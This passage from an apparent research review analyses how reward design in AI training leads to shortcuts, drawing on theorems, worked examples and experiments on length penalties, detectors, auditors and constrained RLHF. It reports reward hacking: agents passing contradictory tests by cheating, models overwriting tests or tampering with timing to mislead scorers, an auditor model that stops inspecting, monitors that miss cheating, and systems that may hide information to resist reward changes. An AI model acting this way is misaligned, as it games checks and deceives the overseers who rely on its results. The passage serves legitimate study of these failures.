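*Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects more generally that economic incentives work through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that agents often fail because they can't do the task. A promise of payment won't help an agent that can't write secure code. The objection is weaker during training, since a reward can also teach a system to do something it couldn't do before. The objection doesn't favour either combined or separate rewards.

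*The designer can change the reward without the system's consent.* A government usually has to pay to change a contract partway through, but a designer can replace a reward that has gone wrong, so choosing a combined reward is less of a commitment than signing a combined contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a very capable system might resist the change or hide information to prevent it.

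### When does an incomplete reward become disastrous?

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, an attribute missing from the reward falls to its minimum if optimisation settles. The resulting loss can be considerable without being disastrous. In one of their examples, a system recommends content, and advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being all count equally. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 for each, for a total of 20. A system whose reward counts only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the others, for a total of 14.1.

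Their second theorem gives the conditions under which total value becomes arbitrarily low. People must value each attribute, and more of each must use up some limited resource. For any given level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set (called compact if it also includes its edges). Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Finally, some attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough.

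For an invented example, let $x$ be a measured attribute and $y$ an unmeasured one, with $x+y\le 0$ and total value

$$U=2-\exp(-x)-\exp(-y)$$

The reward counts only $x$, and the system starts with too little of it:

| Measured, $x$ | Unmeasured, $y$ | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.09 |
| 2 | −2 | −5.52 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.42 |

The reward improves at every step, while total value rises once and then collapses. If $y$ can't fall below −1, the damage stops at −1.09. If total value were simply $x+y$, each unit lost would be offset by the unit gained, and the system could continue forever without lowering total value. The collapse therefore requires both that $y$ can fall far and that each further unit lost does more damage than the one before.

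The theorem covers every reward that increases with the attributes it includes and leaves at least one out. Adding running costs to a build reward doesn't make it safe, and neither does splitting it into two rewards if a policy can still gain reward by sacrificing something that neither includes. Preventing the system from changing the missing attributes does help, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a real gain. A company could apply this to the booking service by locking the backups and input checks, but it would first have to know that these need locking.

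### Changing the reward before it does damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let a person inspect the result at regular intervals and then change the reward or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

They get a better result by assuming that the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unmeasured attribute only to gain more of a measured one. At each inspection, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. Total value then rises, as long as the system changes the world slowly enough between inspections. The guarantee ends when the most valuable attribute outside the reward adds as much value per unit of resource as the least valuable one inside it. The proof also assumes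 that value has diminishing returns and that the resource limit is a smooth, convex function.

In the example, $x$ is worth about 2.72 per unit at the start and $y$ only 0.37, so the person rewards $x$. Once both reach zero, a unit of each is worth the same, and she should stop. If the system moves by a quarter of a unit between inspections, she can stop it at zero without any loss. If it moves by three units, it reaches $x=2$ before the next inspection, and total value is −5.52, much worse than at the start.

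Regular updates favour combined rewards when people notice harm quickly, because they can keep the savings and correct the reward before much damage is done. But the model assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world, including any harm, and can put any attribute into the reward, limited only by how many fit at once. In practice, she may be unable to do either. Some harm, such as the harm from the canned replies, is visible, but she has no dependable score for it to add to the reward. The model also assumes that a lost attribute can recover, but lost customer records do not come back.

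### Effort moves to what the evaluation covers

Wang and Huang study a less dramatic problem, in which a system does too little of something nobody evaluates. The true value of quality $i$ is $w_i$ per unit, and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation. (Here $w_i$ has nothing to do with the weight on savings.) They assume that the system behaves as if its weights were

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

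The number $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Near 1, the evaluation drives nearly all of the system's behaviour, and near 0 the system has almost completely adopted the designer's aims.

Take two equally valuable qualities, each with a true weight of 1 and equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to spend half the effort on each. Now suppose that $\lambda=0.5$ and that the evaluation covers only the first quality, with a weight of 1. The system's weights are $0.5\times1+0.5\times1=1$ for the measured quality and 0.5 for the other. If $a$ is the share of effort spent on the measured one, the system maximises

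$$\sqrt{a}+0.5\sqrt{1-a}$$

At the best point, $\sqrt{1-a}=0.5\sqrt{a}$, which gives $a=0.8$. The unmeasured quality's share of effort falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Total value falls from 1.41 to 1.34, or by about 5%, because the first bits of effort on each quality are the most productive. Other settings give:

| λ | Weight on the measured quality | Share of effort for the unmeasured quality | Total value lost |
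|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 (limit) | 1 | 0% | 29% |

Surprisingly, the system in the first row does best with no reward at all. In Wang and Huang's model, the system always uses a fixed amount of effort, so a reward can only change where that effort goes, whereas Hart's separate builder does nothing without a reward. Wang and Huang's model can therefore describe how a reward for savings affects other qualities, but not whether the savings are worth it.

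The contract model does give some indication that broadening a combined reward can be an improvement even when it makes the remaining neglect worse. With three equally valuable qualities and the same $\lambda$, rewarding one leaves each of the other two with 17% of the effort, and total value is 5.7% below the ideal. Rewarding two leaves the third with only 11%, but the loss shrinks to 3.8%.

### How inevitable is the distortion?

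Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural inevitability" and present their axioms as impossible to deny. Some are hard to dispute: quality has many aspects, evaluations miss some, and effort is limited. But much of the result also depends on the formula for $\tilde w_i$, which the proof needs and which they introduce separately as a "behavioral regularity assumption".

The formula assumes that any aims the system has adopted give each quality the same weight as the designer does. Suppose that earlier training has instead given the unmeasured quality a weight of 2. Its effective weight in the example is then $0.5\times2=1$, the same as the measured quality's, and the system divides its effort equally. The axioms allow this balance but don't guarantee it. Even under the formula, there may be no loss if the ideal plan already puts no effort into an unmeasured quality, because the evaluation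 can't reduce that effort any further.

Wang and Huang also assume that each quality depends only on its own effort. In practice, one kind of work often helps or hinders another, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes of models with several tasks. Wang and Huang expect such links to reduce the distortion without removing it, and extending the example supports this. If effort on the measured quality raises the unmeasured one by the same amount, the loss in total value falls from 5% to 1%.

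Their argument about single scores is less convincing. They claim that one overall score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator is, which would count heavily against combined rewards. A single score does lose information about which quality was poor, but it can still encourage every quality that raises it. In their own formula, the system maximises a sum, which is a single number. If a reward adds both qualities with equal weights, the system divides its effort equally between them.

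Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, much as the water company in Ghana benefited from keeping poor records. They say they haven't proved this.

### Neglecting a quality and actively harming it

In Wang and Huang's model, a system can neglect a quality completely, but it cannot put effort into making it worse, as Hart's builder does when he puts up the fence. Even complete neglect loses only 29% of total value in the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows a system to reduce what was already there, so its losses can be much larger.

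The booking service could suffer either kind of damage. Deleting the template's backups is active harm, and a separate build reward gives the builder no reason to do it. If the template had no input checks and the acceptance tests didn't look for them, the builder might neglect to write any, whether the rewards were combined or separate. The company would have to test for the checks, require them, or rely on habits the system learned in earlier training.

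## Do trained systems take such shortcuts, and does penalising detected ones stop them?

The contract model predicts that a system penalised for the resources it uses will drop any step that uses resources but earns no reward. For a language model, that step is often a check, such as rereading a calculation or running one more test. Experiments that penalise token use or tool calls are therefore the most relevant, though most score only the final answer.

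### Charging for tokens

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the charge. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer of $L$ tokens earns

$$1-\gamma L$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on savings. Withholding the reward from wrong answers doesn't always protect accuracy. Suppose that a model needs 8,000 tokens to solve a hard problem reliably, while a guess takes 1,000 tokens and is right a quarter of the time. If $\gamma$ is 1/10,000, solving earns 0.2 and guessing earns 0.225 on average, so training favours the guess. If $\gamma$ is 1/100,000, solving earns 0.92 and guessing about 0.25. Designers therefore keep $\gamma$ small, but according to *Think Dense, Not Long*, simply mixing a length charge with a reward for correct answers still often lowers performance.

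*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a sharp collapse in accuracy once answers become shorter than the model needs. In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) raise the penalty on length while accuracy is high and lower it when accuracy drops. Their models wrote much shorter reasoning and largely kept their accuracy. The method relies on an accuracy score, so it can't respond to a loss that nobody scores.

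Reduced checking may be such a loss. *AALC* (2025) trained models with a length penalty that also takes accuracy into account. The models wrote far less and kept their accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, but they set goals and verified their work less often. Those two habits had contributed most to the length. Much of the lost checking may have been unnecessary, since dropping it did no harm that the benchmarks could detect.

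The reasoning that training removes might be useful in other tasks. Suppose that a check uses 500 tokens, raises the chance of passing the tests from 95% to 96%, and catches half of the security flaws that the tests miss. If $\gamma$ is 1/20,000, the extra tokens lower the reward by about 0.024 and the higher pass rate raises it by at most 0.01, so training discourages the check. The security flaws it catches don't affect the reward. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) warns that methods for shortening reasoning often fail to account for risks of this kind, including security weaknesses and invented facts.

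### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

People can sometimes notice a shortcut by reading a model's reasoning, so a charge for tokens could also make harm harder to see. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this with three models and 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They compared three ways of shortening the reasoning:

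- cutting off every response at a fixed length;
- naming a target length and penalising departures from it in either direction;
- favouring the shorter of several correct responses to the same problem.

They then showed a second model the reasoning on one question and asked it to predict the trained model's answer to a related question. If the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from $a_0$ to $a_1$, its score is

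$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

For example, an improvement from 70% to 80% scores one third. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In one model, a target length shortened the reasoning by around 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to about 21%. But favouring shorter correct responses shortened another model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning is not always less informative.

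Most of the loss occurred because the models' answers became less consistent. One model had originally predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others. After training with target lengths, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The reward scored only mathematics, so this change could not affect it. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals, so some of the loss may come from the extra mathematics training rather than the length penalty.

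They also tested whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell when a hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis, had changed the answer. The monitor mostly still could, though its performance could decline when the reasoning became very short compared with the original. Using moderately fewer tokens therefore doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of oversight.

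### Charging for tool calls

An agent often needs a tool call to check something. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges for calls only above a budget $B$. An agent that makes $n$ calls loses

$$\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,n-B)}{B}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the charge. An agent that can finish in seven calls with a budget of ten can use the other three for checking at no cost. The charge doesn't give it a reason to do so, however.

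The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty in the opposite direction. A coding agent earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.1 points if it stops before making a minimum number of calls. This discourages giving up early, but calls that check nothing also count toward the minimum.

*VeriCUA* (2026) rewards checking more directly. It trains a model to judge whether other agents have completed their tasks, and the judge can investigate before it decides. If the reward depended only on correct verdicts, it would be the same whether or not the judge had investigated, and a penalty for calls would make it higher for a correct verdict reached without investigating. The reward in *VeriCUA* therefore also depends on whether the judge investigated. It is easy to record whether the judge investigated, but harder to score how well it did so.

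### Cheating that saves no effort

Coding agents also pass tests without solving the task, though often not to save anything. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 realistic software tasks when one expected result in each was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On simpler problems with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%.

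These agents often did more work than they needed to, because stopping to report the conflict was acceptable and took the least work. When Zhong and colleagues added an explicit way to hand a task back to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A penalty for using tokens might even discourage this kind of cheating, because stopping uses fewer of them, but the experiment included no such penalty.

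They also cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models such as o3 tampered with the timing function to mislead the scoring program. This lowers the measured cost without lowering the real one.

These models date from 2025, and the benchmark can't show which rewards led to the cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed cheating develop during training. They also cite more recent evidence from Anthropic, which reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its model cheated on machine-learning tasks by using the test data.

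In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small model, earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. A flaw in the setup let the model's code replace the tests with its own. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of the same flaw, found that the model did this in only 0.09% of responses before training. With 256 responses in each training step, that is about one attempt every four steps. That was enough for the model to learn to exploit the flaw within about 100 steps. After training, it relied on replaced tests in about 79% of its responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem and replaced the tests anyway, which saved no effort.

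In the longer runs by Wong and colleagues, all ten models trained on the harder problems ended up cheating when nothing was done to prevent it, compared with 60% of those trained on easier ones. Models succeed honestly more often on easier problems, which gives training more honest solutions to reinforce.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that such behaviour was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning. Its researchers used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. Wong and colleagues put the same flaw in every problem, which may explain why their results differed. A system is probably more likely to learn a shortcut that works everywhere, such as leaving out backups, than one it has to reinvent for each task.

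### Missed cases and false alarms

Wong and colleagues next subtracted points whenever a detector flagged a response. To see how much accuracy matters, they simulated detectors that made random mistakes. Suppose that the detector is right 90% of the time, the penalty is 3 points, and an honest attempt passes the tests 35% of the time. The average rewards are then

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$$

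$$\text{honest: } 0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25$$

Honest work pays better. If the detector is right only 70% of the time, cheating earns 1.4 and honest work 0.65.

More generally, let $R$ be the reward for passing and $s$ the chance that an honest attempt passes. If the detector catches a share $q$ of the shortcuts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest attempts, honest work pays better when the penalty $F$ satisfies

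$$F>\frac{(1-s)R}{q-f}$$

With $R=3$ and $s=0.35$, the required penalties are:

| Shortcuts caught | Honest attempts flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 60% | 5% | 3.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| 30% | 5% | 7.8 |
| 50% | 50% | No penalty is enough |

A detector that catches 60% of shortcuts and rarely accuses honest work can therefore be more useful than one that catches 70% but often accuses honest work. The formula also helps explain why Wong and colleagues found no reduction in cheating when the penalty was small or the detector caught few cases. A penalty worth half the reward for passing would be 1.5 points here, too little even with the best detector in the table.

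Heavier penalties and more sensitive detectors reduced cheating but caused other problems. When the penalty rose with the detector's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for passing, 40% of the runs ended with a model that gave almost only wrong answers. False alarms can also discourage good work. In *Steering RL Training*, a language model used as the detector caught about 85% to 95% of the shortcuts, but only about half of its flags were correct. Penalties based on those flags gave some protection against cheating, but the trained model learned much less about coding.

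Real detectors did worse than the table suggests. Wong and colleagues tried a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity, and a language model that read each response. Most runs still ended in cheating, and simulated detectors that were right 70% of the time did as well as or better than real ones that were at least that accurate before training. The earlier study had more encouraging results with the probe, but it used only three runs of 200 steps for each method, while the later one used ten runs of 400.

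### When inspections are rare

An inspection may be very accurate but too slow to use on every training episode. A designer who inspects 1 in 1,000 of 10,000 episodes checks only about 10. If the system takes a shortcut in 5% of episodes, those 10 may well include none of the shortcuts. Even if the designer catches one, the system is trained on one penalised shortcut and hundreds of rewarded ones.

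A larger penalty can make up for this on average, but it may not help in practice. Wong and colleagues used a common training method that generates several responses to the same problem, 16 in their case. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an inspector penalises one response and the other 15 all earn the same reward. The penalised response then gets a training signal of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, whether the penalty is ten points or a million.

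If some of those 15 responses are right and others wrong, an enormous penalty makes the gap between the penalised response and the rest so large that the difference between right and wrong answers almost disappears. All 15 get a signal of about +0.26. So with this method, a huge penalty can't replace frequent inspection.

Penalties work better when a program can check every attempt for a specific forbidden action. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward for their results, those rewards provide no training signal. A penalty can still provide one by scoring responses that broke a rule below those that kept it. *RLVP* (2026) concludes that such a penalty, paired with credit for keeping the rule, teaches the rule reliably and efficiently.

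This conclusion covers rules that don't affect the reward for results. In the booking service, a program could easily check whether the backups still exist, but under a combined reward the builder loses 15,000 dollars in savings by keeping them. The penalty would have to outweigh those savings as well.

### An auditor that stops looking

A second AI model can inspect far more often than people can, but its behaviour also depends on its reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may inspect the answers. Suppose a misleading answer earns the solver an extra $\Omega$, but the solver loses $D$ if the auditor inspects that answer. Honest answers then have a higher expected reward if $aD>\Omega$, where $a$ is the inspection rate.

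The auditor earns $G$ for catching a misleading answer, pays $k$ for each inspection, and loses a further $m$ if the answer turns out to be honest. If a share $h$ of the answers is honest, an inspection is worthwhile when

$$(1-h)G-hm-k>0$$

Neither model has a reason to change its behaviour when

$$a=\frac{\Omega}{D}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h=\frac{G-k}{G+m}$$

The solver's penalty $D$ affects only how often the auditor inspects. In an invented example with $\Omega=1$, $D=4$, $G=4$ and $k=m=1$, the auditor inspects 25% of answers, and 60% of answers are honest. Raising $D$ to 10 cuts the inspection rate to 10% but leaves the share of honest answers at 60%, so the share of all answers that are both misleading and uninspected rises from 30% to 36%. Raising the auditor's reward $G$ from 4 to 9 works better because it increases the share of honest answers to 80%.

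In the prison example, a higher fine discouraged the shortcut because the government kept inspecting at the same rate. Here the auditor inspects less once the solver becomes more honest. The balance isn't stable, so two models in training may never settle there. The formulas are therefore more useful for understanding the incentives than for predicting behaviour.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. In their experiment, the solver wrote Python code or declined the task, and the auditor could write a test that it predicted the code would fail. Both started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. After each of 80 rounds, a controller measured the results and chose among eight sets of rewards. It favoured sets that had worked well but kept trying the others.

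Under one fixed set of rewards that looked reasonable, the auditor nearly stopped inspecting. As correct solutions became more common, it had too little reason to inspect, and partway through training it declined to challenge the code 99.7% of the time. This resembles a cost-saving shortcut more closely than the solver's mistakes do, because the auditor avoided the costs of inspection and errors went undetected.

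With changing rewards, the proportion of tasks on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. This hallucination rate, as the researchers call it, was 52% lower than that of the best of the main alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75%, about 32% lower than the 84% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for correctness.

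The solver achieved this mainly by declining more tasks. It solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the solver with the fixed reward. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 85% of the problems and on 99% of those it would have declined. These figures imply that it normally declined about 29%, enough to account for the whole reduction. Declining a task it would almost certainly fail is still an improvement if a wrong program does more harm than no program. However, each method had only one training run, and the researchers had exact tests to identify wrong programs.

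They also propose a protocol for cases where only an expensive and imperfect judge can identify errors. The judge would review every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random sample of the rest. An auditor that avoided work by not flagging answers could then lose reward for the errors it missed. The random sample would still have to be large enough to include some of those errors, a problem that also arises when inspecting 1 episode in 1,000.

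### What remains visible after training

Penalising detected misbehaviour can teach a system to conceal it, so fewer alarms don't prove there are fewer shortcuts. Monitors often miss misbehaviour even without such training. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language models used as monitors recognised 86–89% of the cheating on simple problems but only 42–65% on realistic software tasks, although nobody had trained the cheating agents against these monitors.

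Wong and colleagues measured how detection changed during training. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, one probe caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of the cases that emerged as the model learned to invent facts. In the coding task, accuracy fell by 43% over three runs for a language-model judge, and by 30–34% for three other judges that weren't used in the training. A company therefore can't assume that a second AI judge will detect what the first one misses.

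Better detectors helped considerably. Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, made it more sensitive and added easier problems. In a medical chat task, these changes cut the rate at which the model agreed with patients' wrong suggestions by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, without lowering performance. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced invention by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The experiments were small, and the researchers knew the flaws in advance, so they knew what the detectors should look for.

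Designers can also leave the detector out of the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* limits how far training can change the model's predictions for the text of the task itself. In three tasks, this kept cheating below 3% without changing the reward, compared with up to 100% under standard training.

Shortcuts seem most likely to stay visible during training when a program can check a specific action or result on every attempt. A monthly restore test still checks backups well if the builder can't alter the test. A language model's score for the help desk's replies is less dependable, because it may become less accurate as the system trains against it. The company can use the score in training, but someone should still read a sample of the exchanges and keep those judgements out of the reward.

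## When do several reward components differ from one combined reward?

A company that trains its builder on a monthly restore test, a help-desk score and the savings in running costs has several reward components. It may list them separately in its records and still be using one combined reward. If each component $r_k$ has a fixed weight $w_k$, then

$$R=\sum_k w_k r_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}[r_k]$$

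Adding the reward components before or after averaging gives the same average reward for any policy, so the same policy has the highest total either way.

In the booking service, careful storage design earns the builder 15,000 dollars under the combined reward, and dropping the backups and input checks earns another 14,000. Suppose the company adds a reward worth 10,000 for passing the restore test, and the builder must keep both protections or drop both. Keeping them earns 25,000 and dropping them earns 29,000, so the builder drops them. An itemised record lets an engineer see that the savings outweighed the failed test, although the record alone doesn't change the builder's choice. She can then raise the test reward above 14,000 dollars, so that the builder earns more by keeping both protections.

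Besides choosing new weights, a designer can change what the system optimises by putting a limit on a component, scaling the components before adding them, or capping the reward for savings.

### A limit instead of a weight

With a limit, the designer asks for the highest average reward $J_R$ among policies whose average cost $J_C$ is at most $d$. The cost here can be anything the designer measures and wants less of, including harm. The usual method turns the limit into a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

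$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\left[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\right]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) gives the standard adjustment, in which $\eta$ sets the size of each step:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\right)$$

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

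In the prison example with $\theta=6$, the government charged the builder for a share $m$ of the harm and had to choose $m$ itself. If it can measure all the harm, it can instead set a limit of, say, 1.2 and let the rule find the charge. The builder chooses $e=1-3\lambda$, as he did with $m$. With $\eta=0.02$, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Price, $\lambda$ | Shortcut, $e$ | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
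| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 2.46 |
| Eventually | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

In each round the builder maximises a weighted sum, so a government that knew the right price could have fixed it at 0.27 from the start and got the same result. The limit is more useful when conditions change. If guards' wages rose and the first unit of the fence saved 5 instead of 3, a builder facing the fixed price would raise the shortcut to 1.2 and the harm to 7.2. Under the limit, the price would rise to 0.6 and the harm would return to 1.2.

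*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought this method to language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model learns to predict the helpfulness judgements and supplies the reward, while another learns to predict harmfulness and supplies the cost. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit. *BeaverTails* (2023) was an early use of the method, and the costs of Alpaca-7B's answers fell after training. A cost model measured this, so the result depends on how well such a model recognises harm.

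A set of answers can meet a limit on average cost even if one of them is dangerous. Safe RLHF limits only the expected cost, so nine answers with a cost of −1 and a dangerous one with a cost of 9 satisfy the limit because they average exactly zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead counts each answer as safe if its own cost is zero or less.

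Later methods change how the limit works, but all of them need a measure of harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive penalty with a fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. It also describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of measured harm and so applies more directly to the problem of averages.

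A limit that the system can't meet causes a different problem. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers required a simulated agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier, which sets how heavily violations are penalised, kept rising until training collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept them bounded and prevented this. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) states all of a robot's goals as limits, so people have to choose the limits but don't have to tune weights by hand.

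### Scaling each component before adding

GRPO, a common training method, adjusts each answer's reward using the average and spread of the rewards for a group of answers to the same problem. When the reward has several components, designers usually add them first and then adjust the total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding reward components before scaling the total within a group of answers can erase differences between them. For example, a group might have two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two components. If the worse answer earns 0 in total and the better one earns 1, scaling gives them training signals of −0.71 and +0.71. The signals are the same if the better answer succeeds on both components and earns 2. GDPO scales each component within the group before adding them, so the signals in the second case become −1.41 and +1.41. It then rescales the signals across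 the whole batch of problems, which keeps them from growing as designers add components.

Scaling each reward component separately doesn't recover every difference between answers. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, two that succeed only on the first component and one that succeeds only on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing. GDPO learns nothing either, contrary to their claim, because the two scaled components cancel exactly when added with equal weights.

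The order of adding and scaling also affects how strongly training favors savings. When all the answers in a group pass the tests and differ only in what they save, GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the weight on savings. Savings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce signals of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. Lowering the weight to discourage shortcuts may therefore do little in such groups. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) observed a similar effect with a bonus for predictions, where training collapsed at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

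GDPO applies the weights after scaling each component, so a low weight on savings keeps that signal small compared with the signals from other problems. It also prevents a component with large differences from outweighing one with small differences. In an ablation in *Two is better than one* (2026), accuracy stayed near its peak with separate scaling and drifted down when the researchers added the components before scaling. But separate scaling can also distort rewards by making a one-dollar difference in savings within one group of answers count as much as a 10,000-dollar difference in another.

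In the main experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. On a tool-calling task, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. The simpler change of leaving out the division by the spread produced no correctly formatted answers.

The mathematics experiments are closer to the problem of savings. Models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of hard competition problems:

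| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, both GRPO and GDPO made the model less accurate on AIME, but GDPO reduced accuracy less. Only GDPO with the conditional length reward improved on the original model there. With the plain reward, GRPO scored up to half a percentage point higher than GDPO on two other benchmarks.

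Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect, probably because staying short was much easier than being right. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) prioritizes correctness by capping search agents' bonus for finding useful material at 0.25, so a fully correct answer still scores higher than a completely wrong one.

There is some evidence against separate scaling. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four runs with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward that gave a bonus only for correct answers. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so those two runs show little about the method. The paper attributes the other two results to extra components diluting the signal for correctness. That is a plausible risk whenever a designer gives minor components the same scale as the main one.

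### Capping the reward for savings

With a cap, the system gets full credit for savings up to an amount $S$ and none beyond it. In the prison example the builder then maximises

$$\min\left(2\sqrt{i}+3e-e^2,\;S\right)-i-e$$

The builder looks for the cheapest way to reach the cap. The next dollar of productive effort saves $1/\sqrt{i}$, while the first dollar spent on the fence saves 3. Productive effort therefore saves more per dollar until $i=1/9$, where it has saved $2/3$ in all. If the cap is $2/3$, he stops there, with $e=0$. The total is 1.22, the same as with a weight of 1/3 on savings.

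| Cap, $S$ | Productive effort | Shortcut | Total if θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2/3 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| None | 1 | 1 | −2.00 |

Capping the credit for savings can work even when lowering the weight on savings does not. In the booking service, every weight low enough to stop the builder from removing the protections also stopped it from choosing the careful storage design. Suppose instead that the company credits savings in full, but only up to 20,000 dollars. The careful design costs 5,000 and saves 20,000, so the builder's reward is 15,000. Removing the protections costs 1,000 and saves 15,000, for a reward of 14,000. Doing both costs 6,000 and is credited with only 20,000 in savings, so the reward is also 14,000. The builder therefore chooses the careful design alone, and total value rises by 25,000.

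But the company has to set the cap quite precisely, because in this example it works only between 19,000 and 21,000 dollars. At 18,000, removing the protections earns the builder 14,000 and the careful design only 13,000, so the builder makes only the harmful change. At 22,000, the builder earns the most by doing both. To find the right range, the company needs a good estimate of how much an honest builder could save.

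A cap also depends on effort being a burden to the system. If effort is no burden, a builder with a cap of 2/3 can reach it through productive effort or by building the fence, and the reward gives him no reason to prefer either. He at least gains nothing by building more of the fence than he needs to reach the cap.

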